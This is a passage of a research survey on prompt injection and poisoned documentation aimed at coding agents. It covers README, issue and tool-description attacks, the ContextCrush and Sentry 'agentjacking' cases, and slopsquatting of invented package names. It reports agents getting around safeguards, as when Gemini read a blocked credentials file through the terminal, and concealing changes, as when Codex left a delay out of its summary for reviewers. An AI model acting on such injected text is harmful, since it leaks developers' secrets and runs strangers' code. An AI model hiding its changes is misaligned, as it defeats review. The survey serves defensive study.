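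This study concerns code, and an agent can run hostile code without obeying a written instruction. But it is relevant to Shmueli's test, where both tasks were to set up an integration from a guide, so the agent could hardly avoid the altered text. An agent that consults the same guide to check one parameter might never use the installation steps.

### Setup instructions in project files

Documentation can give an agent the wrong package name, the wrong source or an unsafe version to install. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested each of these separately. They altered README files, lists of required packages and build files in small Python projects, then asked agents to read the files, install the dependencies and check that the project worked. The request contained no hint about security.

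The experiments covered nine combinations of a model and an application that runs it, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. An agent passed only if it avoided or reported the problem before installing anything, because a Python package can run code during installation. The next table adds up the results for all nine combinations in six of the cases.

| What the agent encountered | Runs in which it caught the problem |
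|---|---|
| An obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 |
| A plausible variant of a real package name | 217 of 270 |
| An untrusted package source on the local machine | 17 of 90 |
| An untrusted package source on the public internet | 30 of 90 |
| A version with a publicly known vulnerability | 0 of 270 |
| An unexpected package suggested by an error message | 90 of 90 |

The agents were good at spotting misspelled package names but poor at questioning where a package came from. Bagmar and Saraf suspect this is because security advisories in the training text often discuss misspelled packages, while extra package sources are a routine part of corporate setups. The perfect score for error messages shows that these models can question an instruction to install something, but they did so much less when the instruction came from a project's normal setup files.

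Such a strength can be narrow. Opus 4.8 passed all 240 runs in the four tests that varied package names across 40 packages, which is consistent with Opus's refusal to add Shmueli's fake dependency. But it installed the vulnerable version in all 60 runs of that test, and named the vulnerability afterwards in 43 of them. A late warning has some value, since a vulnerable package may do no harm until the program uses the faulty part, and the developer has time to update it. A malicious package may already have done damage by then.

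The application running the model also affected the outcome. Bagmar and Saraf gave Opus 4.8 the same project in two applications. It caught the untrusted local source in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code and 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. With the source on the public internet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, catching it in 0 of 10 runs in Claude Code and 10 of 10 in Copilot CLI. The researchers credit Claude Code's pause before running a command and the security guidance Copilot CLI gives the model. These explanations are plausible, but the applications differ in other ways and the experiment did not isolate either feature. The results do show that a model's success rate in one application may not hold in another.

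In an earlier study, *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in 500 README files from public projects, telling the agent to send a private file to an outside server. Their main agent could operate a computer and ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. It sent the file in up to 85% of runs, and it also followed links from a README and acted on instructions in the linked pages. Because the model is old and the agent had wide permissions, this rate should not be used as an estimate for a current model.

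Kao and colleagues also asked 15 people with experience of README files to review three altered files each. No reader identified the inserted instruction as suspicious in any of the 45 reviews, though a few had a vague sense that something was inappropriate. The researchers asked the readers to improve the text's clarity and did not mention security, so the result does not show how well a careful security review would do. The task was closer to a maintainer's review of a routine documentation change, which is how an altered guide would enter a collection such as Context Hub.

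### Instructions in issue reports

On many public projects, anyone can file an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) added harmful requests to issues and told coding agents to resolve the issues. They tested Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code with GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the agents carried out the harmful request in 66.5% of runs.

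That is 2,776 of 4,176 runs, according to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*. All the test cases were variants of six issues from two Python projects, and every run used the same request from the developer. Thousands of runs can give a precise rate for those six issues but little evidence about issues in general.

The rate also depended heavily on what the issue asked for. In Daniel Vaughan's summary of the paper, *IssueTrojanBench: 79% Attack Success Rate* (2026), the figures are as follows:

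| What the issue asked the agent to do | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Install an attacker's package | 96.6% |
| Weaken the project's rules for agents | 84.7% |
| Leave a script that would run again later | 59.8% |
| Overload the machine | 24.9% |

The agents complied most often with the request that looks most like ordinary development work. This request matters most for documentation, since manuals contain many instructions to install packages. The second row also supports Shmueli's finding about CLAUDE.md, because agents again changed files that would guide later agents.

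Vaughan's breakdown by product is less reliable. Each product accounted for a third of the runs, so the three rates should average 66.5%, the overall rate, but they average about 62%. The summary also gives 41.1% for both Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6, although half of Claude Code's runs used GPT-5.4. That figure probably applies only to Sonnet. Singh and colleagues' conclusion does not depend on this breakdown. They found that almost all refusals came from the models rather than the applications' protections, and that Sonnet 4.6 was more selective than the GPT models about actions with serious consequences.

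The request succeeded 72.2% of the time whether it was in the issue itself or on a linked website. An agent that reads a manual page during the same task would receive a request placed there in much the same way. But a developer who tells an agent to resolve an issue has made the issue part of the task, so the agent has some reason to treat its contents as the developer's wishes. A manual page that the agent looked up on its own lacks that endorsement, so the rate for issues may overstate how readily agents obey requests in manual pages.

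### Unsafe examples in retrieved code

The documents discussed so far contained instructions for the agent, but documentation can also mislead through an example that the agent copies. In retrieval-augmented code generation, a system searches a stored collection for code similar to the task and gives it to the model as a guide. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) examines what happens when some of the stored examples contain security flaws.

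Vulnerability depended on how much the attacker knew. Attackers who knew what users would ask for brought one of the study's measures of vulnerability to 0.42 with only seven flawed examples, about 0.075% of the collection. When attackers could see only the collection, the same measure reached just 0.09, even with 20% of the collection poisoned. For popular products, it may be more realistic to assume that attackers know what users will ask, since anyone can guess that developers will ask how to add a sign-in page or take a payment.

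The flawed examples hardly changed how closely the generated code resembled the expected solution, so a developer who checks only that the code works would be unlikely to notice a problem. Refusing to follow instructions in tool results would not protect a model from flawed examples either, because a code example contains no instructions. The collections that supply documentation to agents contain many code examples.

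The experiment shows that a flaw can pass from retrieved code into generated code. Its setup was simpler than that of a modern coding agent, which can run tests, read the library's source code and compare several examples, so the measured rates may not apply to an agent that checks its work.

### Providers with interests of their own

In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how far a provider can steer an assistant towards its own product. The assistant ran on GPT-5, and six language models, including GPT-5, played the users. In each case the assistant could recommend one of three products, and the simulated user then decided whether to accept the recommendation.

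The provider of one product could add text to that product's information, but it knew nothing about the user and could not change the facts about any product. In the neutral condition, the added text contained no steering. In the full attack, it told the assistant to keep the provider's product in focus, relate it to what the assistant knew about the user, and offer help with next steps. Wang and colleagues ran 144 test cases per condition for each pairing of a simulated user with one of three test environments. The table shows the average share of simulated users who chose the provider's product.

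| Test environment | Neutral text | Steering text | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

Users chose the provider's product more often in all 18 pairings. In PARE, with GPT-5 as the user, the share who chose either of the two competing products fell from 24.3% to 1.4%. The largest additional effect came from relating the product to the user's circumstances. The provider lacked the information to do this itself, but the assistant had legitimate access to it and used it on the provider's behalf.

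When the researchers replayed 43 proposals, making the text longer raised the simulated users' acceptance rate only from 55.8% to 60.5%, while proposals that correctly matched the product to the user's needs reached 90.7%. The users rejected every proposal with the wrong configuration. They also chose the provider's product less often when it was worse or more expensive than the alternatives.

A developer who asks an agent to compare sign-in libraries is in a similar position, because the agent will probably read each vendor's own description. If one of those descriptions steers the agent, the developer will receive advice that serves the vendor more than it appears to. Checks on package names or dangerous commands would not catch this, because every fact in the answer may be correct and every action within the agent's permissions.

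The size of the effect in real life is uncertain because the people and products were artificial and every product met the user's main requirements. In a smaller test with conversations of up to five exchanges, full approval of the provider's goal rose from 2 to 6 of 25 tasks (8% to 24%). The provider's text also contained directions to the assistant, in forms borrowed from earlier work on prompt injection, so the experiment does not show that ordinary marketing language has the same effect.

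### Tool poisoning and newer models

Researchers have studied poisoned tool descriptions more than altered manuals. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, tried four such attacks on seven MCP applications in November 2025. Cursor allowed all four, while Claude Desktop refused to read private files even though it had permission. Many of the refusals came mainly from the underlying model rather than the application. The benchmark *MCPTox* (2025) covers 45 real servers and 20 agents, with attack success rates of up to 72.8%. When its researchers moved injections designed for tool results into tool descriptions, the success rate dropped sharply. A model can evidently respond differently to the same text in the two positions, so success rates for poisoned descriptions are a poor guide to how agents handle documentation, which reaches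 them as a tool result.

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, November 2026) tested the most recent models in any of these experiments. It ran 45 attack scenarios on combinations of 18 models and 12 software frameworks for building agents and, unlike many earlier tests, let the tools execute. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of runs overall, but the rate varied widely between models. It was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 1.5% (8 of 530 runs) for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. The choice of framework made little difference, with nine of the twelve having rates between 23% and 26%.

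These low rates are good evidence that the best models of 2026 usually resist crude instructions from a tool server. However, a newer model is not necessarily safe. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified an instruction as a prompt injection and still carried it out, much as Sonnet had in Shmueli's test months earlier.

A model that resists orders can still follow bad advice. Opus 4.8 gave in to only 1.5% of the poisoned tools, but it installed a vulnerable package in all 60 of Bagmar and Saraf's runs. That package was part of the task, and bad advice in documentation is likely to be part of the task too. The models on sale in December 2026 are newer than any in these studies and may well do better on both tests, but an improvement on one is weak evidence of an improvement on the other.

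### Why the rates do not form a ranking

The studies measured different events, as the next table shows, so these percentages are not directly comparable. They do not establish, for example, that README files are more dangerous than tool descriptions.

| Study | Text or files altered | What counted as success | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmueli | Two integration guides | The package's name in the project's requirements or code | 0% to 100%, by model |
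| Zhu and colleagues | Configuration and test files | A secret reached a test server | 8.6% to 45.5%, by task |
| Kao and colleagues | README files | A private file reached an outside server | Up to 85% |
| Singh and colleagues | Issues and linked material | The agent carried out the harmful request | 66.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | A provider's product information | A simulated user chose the product | 60.6% to 86.9%, by environment |
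| Shaikh and Montaruli | Mostly tool descriptions | At least a call to the attacker's tool | 22.9% |

Even within one study, the attack success rate can change severalfold depending on what counts as success. Shaikh and Montaruli reported an overall rate of 22.9%, but 64.9% of the successful attacks went no further than a call to the attacker's tool, and only 12.1% ended with confirmed theft of a secret. If they had counted only confirmed theft, the same model behavior would have given an overall rate of about 3%.

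Kao and colleagues tested several models in a simulation, counting an attack as successful if the agent called a function that would have leaked data. The success rates ranged from 46% to 79%. They warn against comparing these with the 85% from their main experiment, in which a file had to leave the machine. Another of their agents, OpenDevin, found the private file and issued the command to send it, but its container blocked the connection. A single success rate cannot show both that the model's judgement failed and that the container prevented the leak.

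An agent can also score well on safety by abandoning the task before it reaches the altered text, which leaves the developer's work unfinished. *CodeIPI*, a benchmark for instructions hidden in issues, code comments and README files, therefore scores resistance, task completion and attack detection separately. *RepoGuardBench* also measures successful repairs alongside resistance, although its main set of 2,340 runs covers only four sizes of one family of open-weight models. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) warns that an MCP security test can be fully reproducible and still report an outcome that depends partly on how the researchers labelled the run rather than on what happened in it.

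The altered texts also differ in how hard they are to detect. Shmueli used a package that did not exist, and a cautious model could discover this by looking it up. Bagmar and Saraf included packages from a plausible but untrusted source, where searching for their names would help less. Neither set is a random sample of misleading documentation, because researchers build cases to expose a weakness. An average over such cases depends on how many easy and hard ones they include.

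Comparisons within a study are more dependable if the researchers changed only one thing at a time. With the same guide, Haiku added a fake package in every run and Opus in none. The same project and model produced different results in Claude Code and Copilot CLI. These differences can help a developer choose a model or an application for a similar task, even if the exact percentages would not be the same.

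All of these rates also apply only after an agent has encountered an altered document. If an agent installs a malicious package from 40% of poisoned manuals, but only one manual in 100,000 is poisoned, it will do so about four times per million manuals it reads. The experiments measure the first rate for particular models and documents, but not how common poisoned manuals are.

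## Weaknesses demonstrated in products that serve or read documentation

Security researchers have also demonstrated attacks on products that developers already use. One successful demonstration proves that the attack is possible with that product, model and settings. It doesn't indicate how often the attack would succeed elsewhere, or whether anybody has tried it on a victim.

Most of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks. These companies have more reason to publish successful attacks than tests in which every agent refused, so the published cases are skewed towards those where agents failed. The basic facts are still fairly reliable, because the vendor acknowledged the finding in four of the five main cases, but claims about scale and urgency deserve more caution.

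### Custom rules in Context7

Until February 2026, Context7 passed on library owners' rules for coding agents unchanged. Noma Security, an AI security company, discovered this weakness and named it ContextCrush.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, anyone with a GitHub account could register a new library on Context7 and write harmful instructions in its rules field. Upstash, which runs Context7, stored the instructions and sent them to every agent that asked about that library. They entered the conversation in an ordinary tool result, next to genuine documentation, and the attacker never had to contact the developer's machine.

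In Noma's test, the AI assistant searched for files where developers commonly keep passwords and keys, sent their contents to a repository that stood in for an attacker's, and then deleted local files under the pretext of tidying up. The assistant could do this because it ran with the developer's permissions.

Checking the message's origin would not have helped, because it did come from Upstash, the company whose server the developer had chosen to install. Library owners can reasonably advise agents on how to use their libraries, and Context7 built the feature for that purpose. But until the fix, Upstash delivered the owners' rules without anyone checking that they contained only such advice.

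A harmful rule has no effect until an agent requests the library it belongs to, and a new library with no users attracts few requests. Noma's researchers pointed out that an attacker can make a malicious library look credible by manipulating its GitHub reputation and the popularity ranking and trust score that Context7 attaches to it. These signals mostly reflect activity around a library or the standing of the account behind it, and an attacker can manufacture activity with extra accounts and automated requests. A high ranking may therefore reflect the attacker's own effort, and a popularity count does not depend on what the rules contain. Upstash also gives some libraries a "verified" status, but has described it as a visual mark on the website that did not yet affect the ranking.

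Only an attacker who did not already control a popular library needed to game the signals. The owner of such a library, or anyone who took over the owner's account, could have written a harmful rule and reached the library's users at once.

Noma reported the weakness on 18 February 2026. Upstash began work the next day and had a fix running on 23 February, and Noma published its findings on 5 March. Upstash now sanitises the rules and has added other safeguards, including a two-stage check for injected instructions in submitted documentation. Nobody has found evidence that a real attacker used the weakness. This lack of evidence is somewhat more informative than usual because Upstash stored the rules and could look through them, whereas many attacks leave traces only on the victims' machines.

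### How severe the Context7 weakness was

The weakness was added to the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, almost six months after the fix. Lutra Security's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* (2026), a copy of the entry, dates the publication of CVE-2026-75130 to 18 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine had called the weakness critical in its report on Noma's findings, but gave no score. Security Arsenal's *CVE-2026-75130* (2026), a post on a security company's blog, gives a score of 9, which is also critical, and attributes it to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

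The NVD has given no score of its own. Its *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026) displays only a score of 6.4, or medium, from VulnCheck, which issued the CVE number. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* gives the same figure. The score uses version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which medium runs from 4.0 to 6.9 and critical starts at 9.0. A CVSS score combines several judgements, and the table pairs VulnCheck's values with their most natural reading for Context7.

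| Factor | Value | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker works over the internet |
| Attack complexity | Low | The attacker has no special defence to get round |
| Attack requirements | None | The attack needs no unusual circumstances |
| Privileges required | Low | The attacker needs an ordinary account |
| User interaction | Passive | The developer only makes a routine request |
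| Harm to the vulnerable system | None | Context7's own servers lose nothing |
| Harm to other systems | High | The attacker can steal and delete the developer's files |

The last two rows show why an attack that can erase a developer's disk is rated medium. Version 4.0 separates harm to the faulty product from harm to other systems and gives the latter less weight. Here, all the harm is to another system, the developer's machine.

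The older version 3.1 of CVSS has no such separation. It uses a single set of values for harm, and a "changed scope" setting raises the score when an attack spreads from the faulty product to something else. Translated into version 3.1, VulnCheck's judgements give 6.05 for impact and 2.27 for exploitability. The changed-scope formula multiplies their sum by 1.08 to get 8.98, then rounds up to 9.0. Security Arsenal's figure probably comes from this calculation, although the post lists no values that would confirm it.

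The two scores therefore don't reflect a disagreement about what an attacker could do. The published score is 6.4, and anyone who quotes a 9 should name the older version and not credit the score to the NVD. Neither score measures how many developers were at risk. The nearest public figures are the server's roughly 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million downloads, but these measure Context7's popularity, not how many people asked about a harmful library.

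Security Arsenal also urges developers to upgrade past version 2.1.2, the last one the CVE entry lists as affected. Upgrading may do little for this weakness, because the public Context7 repository contains only the program that connects an agent to the service. The software that collects and returns the documentation is private and runs on Upstash's servers. Upstash probably made the fix there. If so, developers with an old copy of the program have received sanitised rules since February. A central service can repair every installation in a few days without its users doing anything, but a mistake in the service also reaches all of them.

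### An integration guide read by Antigravity

The company behind Context7 could filter an attacker's text before it reached the agent, but an agent that opens a web page directly has no such intermediary. Google launched Antigravity, a code editor built around its Gemini models, in November 2025, and several researchers reported weaknesses in it within days. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes one that an attacker could exploit through an integration guide.

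The user in this demonstration wanted to connect an application to a payments feature in Oracle's business software, found a guide online and gave Gemini the address. The guide was on an enthusiasts' blog, not on Oracle's site, and a passage halfway through was in type too small for a person to notice. The passage led Gemini to conclude that it had to submit code and credentials to a nonexistent tool that would supposedly help the user understand the integration.

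Antigravity had two protections that might have stopped the theft. By default, Gemini could not open files excluded from version control, and such files often hold credentials. When blocked, Gemini read the file through the terminal, which the setting did not cover. Antigravity also limited its browser to a list of websites, but the default list included a public service where anyone can create a web address and see the requests sent to it. Gemini put the credentials and code into such an address, and a second agent that controlled the browser opened it.

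PromptArmor used the settings that Antigravity recommended to new users, which let the agent decide when to ask a human to review its plans and commands. The browser feature also had to be on, though PromptArmor found three other ways to get data out without it.

The user had chosen the guide, so the agent had reason to follow its integration steps. But no sensible reading of those steps would include sending credentials to a third party, and Gemini should have refused. The two protections failed because of ordinary software faults. Google could have removed one website from a list and applied the file restriction to the terminal without first solving prompt injection.

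Google's response was to warn users, when they first open Antigravity, that the product carries a risk of data theft. PromptArmor did not report its findings privately before publishing, on the grounds that Google evidently already knew about the risk. *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, published by Embrace The Red, describes five weaknesses. Embrace The Red had reported similar weaknesses in May 2025 to Windsurf, whose code Google had licensed for Antigravity. CovertSwarm, a security testing company, writes that Google acknowledged the researchers' findings, and that the weaknesses were still present when CovertSwarm ran its own tests.

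### Error reports read through Sentry's tool server

Sentry collects error reports from running applications. Its tool server lets a coding agent read those reports, so a developer can ask the agent to fix the errors. A report can contain advice on how to resolve the error, and an agent uses that advice much as it would use a troubleshooting page, even though the report isn't documentation.

Anyone can send Sentry an error report about somebody else's application, because the key that identifies the application is visible in the website's code. Visitors' browsers need the key to report errors, and Sentry treats it as safe to publish because it only permits sending. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how Tenet used such a key to submit an invented error, formatted so that part of it looked like Sentry's own guidance on a fix. When a developer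 asked an agent to deal with the open errors, the agent fetched the report through the tool server, took the false guidance as genuine and ran a package from the public npm registry. The package was Tenet's and harmless, but it ran with the developer's permissions, so a malicious one could have reached cloud keys, access tokens and private code.

Tenet says that every action in this chain is authorised, so conventional security products don't detect it. The actions were authorised in the sense that the developer's account is permitted to install any package. But the developer had asked for a repair to the application, and nobody with the right to direct the agent had asked for Tenet's package. The tool result mixed Sentry's text with a stranger's, and the agent had no reliable way to tell them apart.

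The reported success rate is 85% across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, but it is unclear what that is a percentage of. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* presents it as the result of controlled tests, while Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* connects it with more than 100 real-world targets. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that assistants at more than 100 organisations, one of them worth about $250 billion, ran the test package. These articles may or may not describe the same trial. If they do, Tenet must have tried at least 118 targets, because 85% of any smaller number is 100 or fewer.

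Tenet also counted 2,388 exposed organisations, meaning those for which it found a valid key that let it submit reports. A successful attack also requires developers who connect a coding agent to Sentry, ask it to fix errors and let it run commands. Some of the 2,388 organisations surely have such developers, but Tenet's count does not support applying the 85% to all of them, which would predict about 2,030 successful attacks.

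Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June 2026. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible", according to The Next Web. Instead, it added a filter for the specific text Tenet had used, which an attacker could presumably reword. Sentry's position has some merit, because it has to accept reports from strangers' browsers, and a well-made false report can look just like a real one. There seems to be less reason to let a report imitate the layout of Sentry's own advice. Removing that formatting, or marking the parts that came from outside, would help a careful model recognize a stranger's text, though it would not stop an agent from obeying it.

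Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not prevent the attack either, just as security rules had not clearly helped Codex in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Tenet concludes that the attack can now be stopped only at the point where the agent acts. This may be right, but Tenet has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It has released a free tool for hardening Cursor and Claude Code, and the page with this conclusion invites readers to book a demonstration of the company's services.

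### A library's own files in a security review

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social and political effects of AI, published a demonstration called Friendly Fire on 8 July 2026. Unusually, the agent's task was to look for danger in the files that misled it.

Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf added a few files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates. One was a program that stood in for malware, disguised to look as if it had been built from the harmless source code beside it. They then changed the README to recommend a security script to contributors, in the friendly tone usual for such files. The script started the disguised program. The README contained no orders to the agent, and geopy's own code did not use the added files.

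The user asked only for security testing of the library. The agent read the README, inspected the script and the program, judged them safe and ran the script without asking. This happened in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and in Codex with GPT-5.5. The researchers designed the files for Sonnet 4.6 and used them unchanged on the other three models.

In some runs, two of the newer models noticed a problem but still ran the program. Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files were not part of the official library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source. Models had sometimes done the same in the controlled experiments. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained injected instructions, neither found them.

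Opus 4.8 had resisted nearly all the poisoned tools in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests but failed here, probably because the false step fitted the task so well. The README's only request was to run a security checker, which is a natural part of a security review. Claude Code had stopped a much cruder attempt, in which the maintainer of a testing library told agents to delete code. A human reviewer might have been wary whatever the wording, because the library was under suspicion and its author should not have been choosing the test.

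Both agents ran in a mode where a separate automated classifier approves commands it judges safe and refers the rest to the user. The Hacker News points out that the attack needs one of these modes, which users have to turn on. The program ran directly on the machine or container that hosted the agent, with no further sandbox. The researchers stopped there and did not attempt any escape.

They report that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but give no rate. From this they draw the much broader conclusion that developers cannot cure the weakness by improving the models. Success against four models from two companies shows that the attack transfers easily, but it can't show that no later model will recognise it. The near misses by Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 suggest that a somewhat more cautious model might. The NCSC makes a better argument for the same conclusion, based on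 how language models process text, which doesn't depend on this demonstration.

AI Now has no security product to sell, but it has a political aim. Its brief urges policymakers to reconsider the rapid deployment of AI agents for cyber defence while these risks remain. It also advises organisations with safety-critical operations that rely on open-source libraries or outside data not to give untrusted data to any agent that can run arbitrary code. Taken literally, this advice would bar those organisations from using almost any coding agent that reads outside documentation. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI took a milder view in ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*, arguing that the finding should not rule out AI for defensive work.

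The researchers informed Anthropic and OpenAI, although the attack falls outside both companies' disclosure programmes. Neither company had answered ITPro's request for comment when its article appeared. There was no patch, and The Hacker News knew of no real attack of this kind at the time. The Hacker News suggests that teams watch for an agent running a script or program solely on the instructions of a README or other documentation. Legitimate work would often show the same sign, since many projects explain their test scripts in such files.

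### An AGENTS.md file written by a dependency

Friendly Fire also worked when the researchers put the misleading text in an agent instruction file, which normally comes from the project's maintainers. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in April 2026, shows that the file can come from another source.

NVIDIA's security researchers set up a small Go program that printed a greeting and depended on a library they had written for the test. A developer asked Codex to change the greeting. Codex worked in an isolated environment without internet access, and building the program there ran the library's code. The code detected that it was running inside Codex and wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project. Outside Codex it did nothing unusual, so a developer who tried the library on an ordinary machine would not have seen this behaviour.

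Codex found the file and followed its instructions. It inserted a five-minute delay into the program and didn't mention the delay in its account of the work. It also added a code comment that caused the model summarising the changes to omit the delay. The developer received a proposed change with a description that matched the original request. The delay was visible in the altered lines, but a reviewer with dozens of proposals might read only the description.

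The agent judged who had written the file by its location in the project. In Shmueli's Context Hub test, the agent itself copied a fake package name from a guide into CLAUDE.md. In both cases, text from outside the project ended up in a file that later readers would take for the team's own guidance.

NVIDIA reported the finding to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked how much the attack added to the usual risk of a malicious dependency and whether a reviewer would see the change. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment because the attacker must already have code running in the project.

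OpenAI's reasoning holds for most of the damage, since a hostile library could have altered the source files without an agent. But an agent makes the attack more adaptable and harder to notice, because it can fit a change to code that the library's author has never seen and then present the result to the developer as its own finished work. In an isolated environment with no internet access, a hostile library has few other ways to do harm, so the agent's proposed change may be its most useful way to affect anything outside. These risks are a reason to treat a newly created instruction file as suspect, which is a narrower task than preventing malicious dependencies altogether.

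NVIDIA recommends measures including pinning dependencies to exact versions, restricting which files an agent can read and write, and setting alerts for unexpected changes to files such as AGENTS.md. It also recommends two of its own products, a scanner for weaknesses in language models and a set of filters for their inputs and outputs.

### Why only Context7 was easy to fix

Upstash needed five days, while the other vendors either changed very little or left the matter to their users. Upstash deserves credit for its speed, but it also had the easiest problem. All the rules passed through its servers and were meant only to help an agent use a particular library. A rule that tells an agent to look for passwords plainly does not serve that purpose, so a filter can reject it with little risk of blocking useful advice.

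Sentry also controls its own server, but the reports it carries can contain almost anything, including commands and file names that a developer needs. With a README or a blog post, there may be no company between the writer and the agent. Then only the agent's makers could act, and this is difficult because a manual is supposed to influence what the agent does. Google and OpenAI each control an agent, and both decided to leave the risk for users to accept or for the existing rules on dependencies to handle.

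A developer who chooses a documentation server is therefore also choosing who can correct its contents. A collection with a single operator is an attractive target, as ContextCrush showed, but the operator can correct a bad entry for everyone at once. An agent that gathers documentation from the open web avoids that single point of failure, but whoever wrote a hostile page may be the only person able to correct it.

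## Measurements of published documentation and public tool servers

The experiments and demonstrations all began with something a researcher had planted. In a study published in August 2026, Alon Hertz and colleagues instead used documentation they had not altered. They searched the llms.txt files that large organisations had already put online for mistakes a stranger could exploit, and then tested whether AI agents would act on them.

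### Unclaimed names on company websites

Hertz and colleagues scanned 6,214 live domains of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies. They found 8,265 files, counting both llms.txt and the longer llms-full.txt, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. On 120 of the sites, a file referred to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered.

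The 120 sites are 1.9% of the 6,214 domains. Some of those domains presumably publish no file, so the share among sites that do is probably higher. It is at most 2.9% if no site had more than one file of each type, because the 8,265 files would then have come from at least 4,133 sites.

The researchers then registered some of the names and published harmless packages under them that reported back when installed. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The agents involved included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

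An ordinary mistake in a manual can therefore put a stranger's code on a large company's machine. How often this happens is unknown, because nobody has counted the agents that read the same lines and either checked the name or had no reason to install anything. An installation also doesn't prove that the agent found the name in llms.txt, since the vendor's ordinary pages may contain the same command. Some reports could have come from security companies, which routinely install new packages on test machines to inspect them. The sample consists of large organisations, so the 1.9% is weak evidence about small open-source projects.

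### An honest page with a missing owner

The sites' own files contained the package names, and nobody had planted instructions for the agents, so this was not indirect prompt injection. The possible causes TechRadar lists are human error, renamed or abandoned packages, copying mistakes and text that a language model made up. A filter for suspicious instructions would find nothing unusual in such a file, and a digital signature would correctly confirm that it came from the company. If a developer had asked for that company's product, installing the package would be part of the agent's job.

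The only thing missing was an owner for the package name, and someone can register the name without any edit to the documentation. An install command that fails on Monday because the package doesn't exist will run a stranger's code on Tuesday if the stranger has registered the name by then. A careful reviewer who read the page on Monday would have found a broken instruction at worst.

If a link in an official file points to an unclaimed domain, anyone who registers that domain controls what an agent reads there and can use it for prompt injection.

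TechRadar recommends that companies clean up their documentation and that agents stop treating documentation as executable instructions. The clean-up would remove today's errors, but companies would have to repeat it because a package that exists now may disappear later. The second recommendation would help less than it seems to, because an agent that doesn't follow a page's instructions can still rely on a package name it finds there. The agent also has to look up who owns the name.

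### Package names that models invent

Language models also produce package names that don't exist, even without misleading documentation. An attacker can register such a name and wait for somebody to install it, which security researchers call slopsquatting. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models the same 39,969 programming prompts in April 2026. In November, Churilov checked the doubtful names against the live PyPI (Python) and npm (JavaScript) package registries.

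| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini is worst in one column and best in the other because it declined, or returned no usable code, for 31.5% of the prompts, and those answers name no packages. Churilov reused the prompts from an earlier study of models from 2023 and 2024, in which commercial models averaged 5.2% of mentions and open-source models 21.7%. The best model in that study scored 3.59%, so the best result has hardly changed in two years, although DeepSeek's open-weight model has caught up with the commercial ones. Churilov tested the five models without the searches that a coding agent can make, and newer models have since replaced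 some of them.

Counting errors can easily inflate such rates. Programmers often install a library under one name and load it in their code under another, and earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some of these loading names as inventions. Fixing this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth and cut the number of names that all five models invented from 127 to 104. These shared names are the most useful to an attacker, because registering just one could reach users of several companies' models.

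Only 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) gained an owner within about six months, so attackers have not rushed to register them. Churilov had accidentally left the list of shared names public during that time, which allowed a comparison. One of the 104 names on the current list gained an owner, against 24 of the 2,178 that had never been public. The groups are too small to rule out a modest effect of publication, and Churilov estimates that the main comparison could only have detected a rise from 1% to at least about 10.5%. At least one of the new packages contained malware, while the only one on the shared list was empty. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

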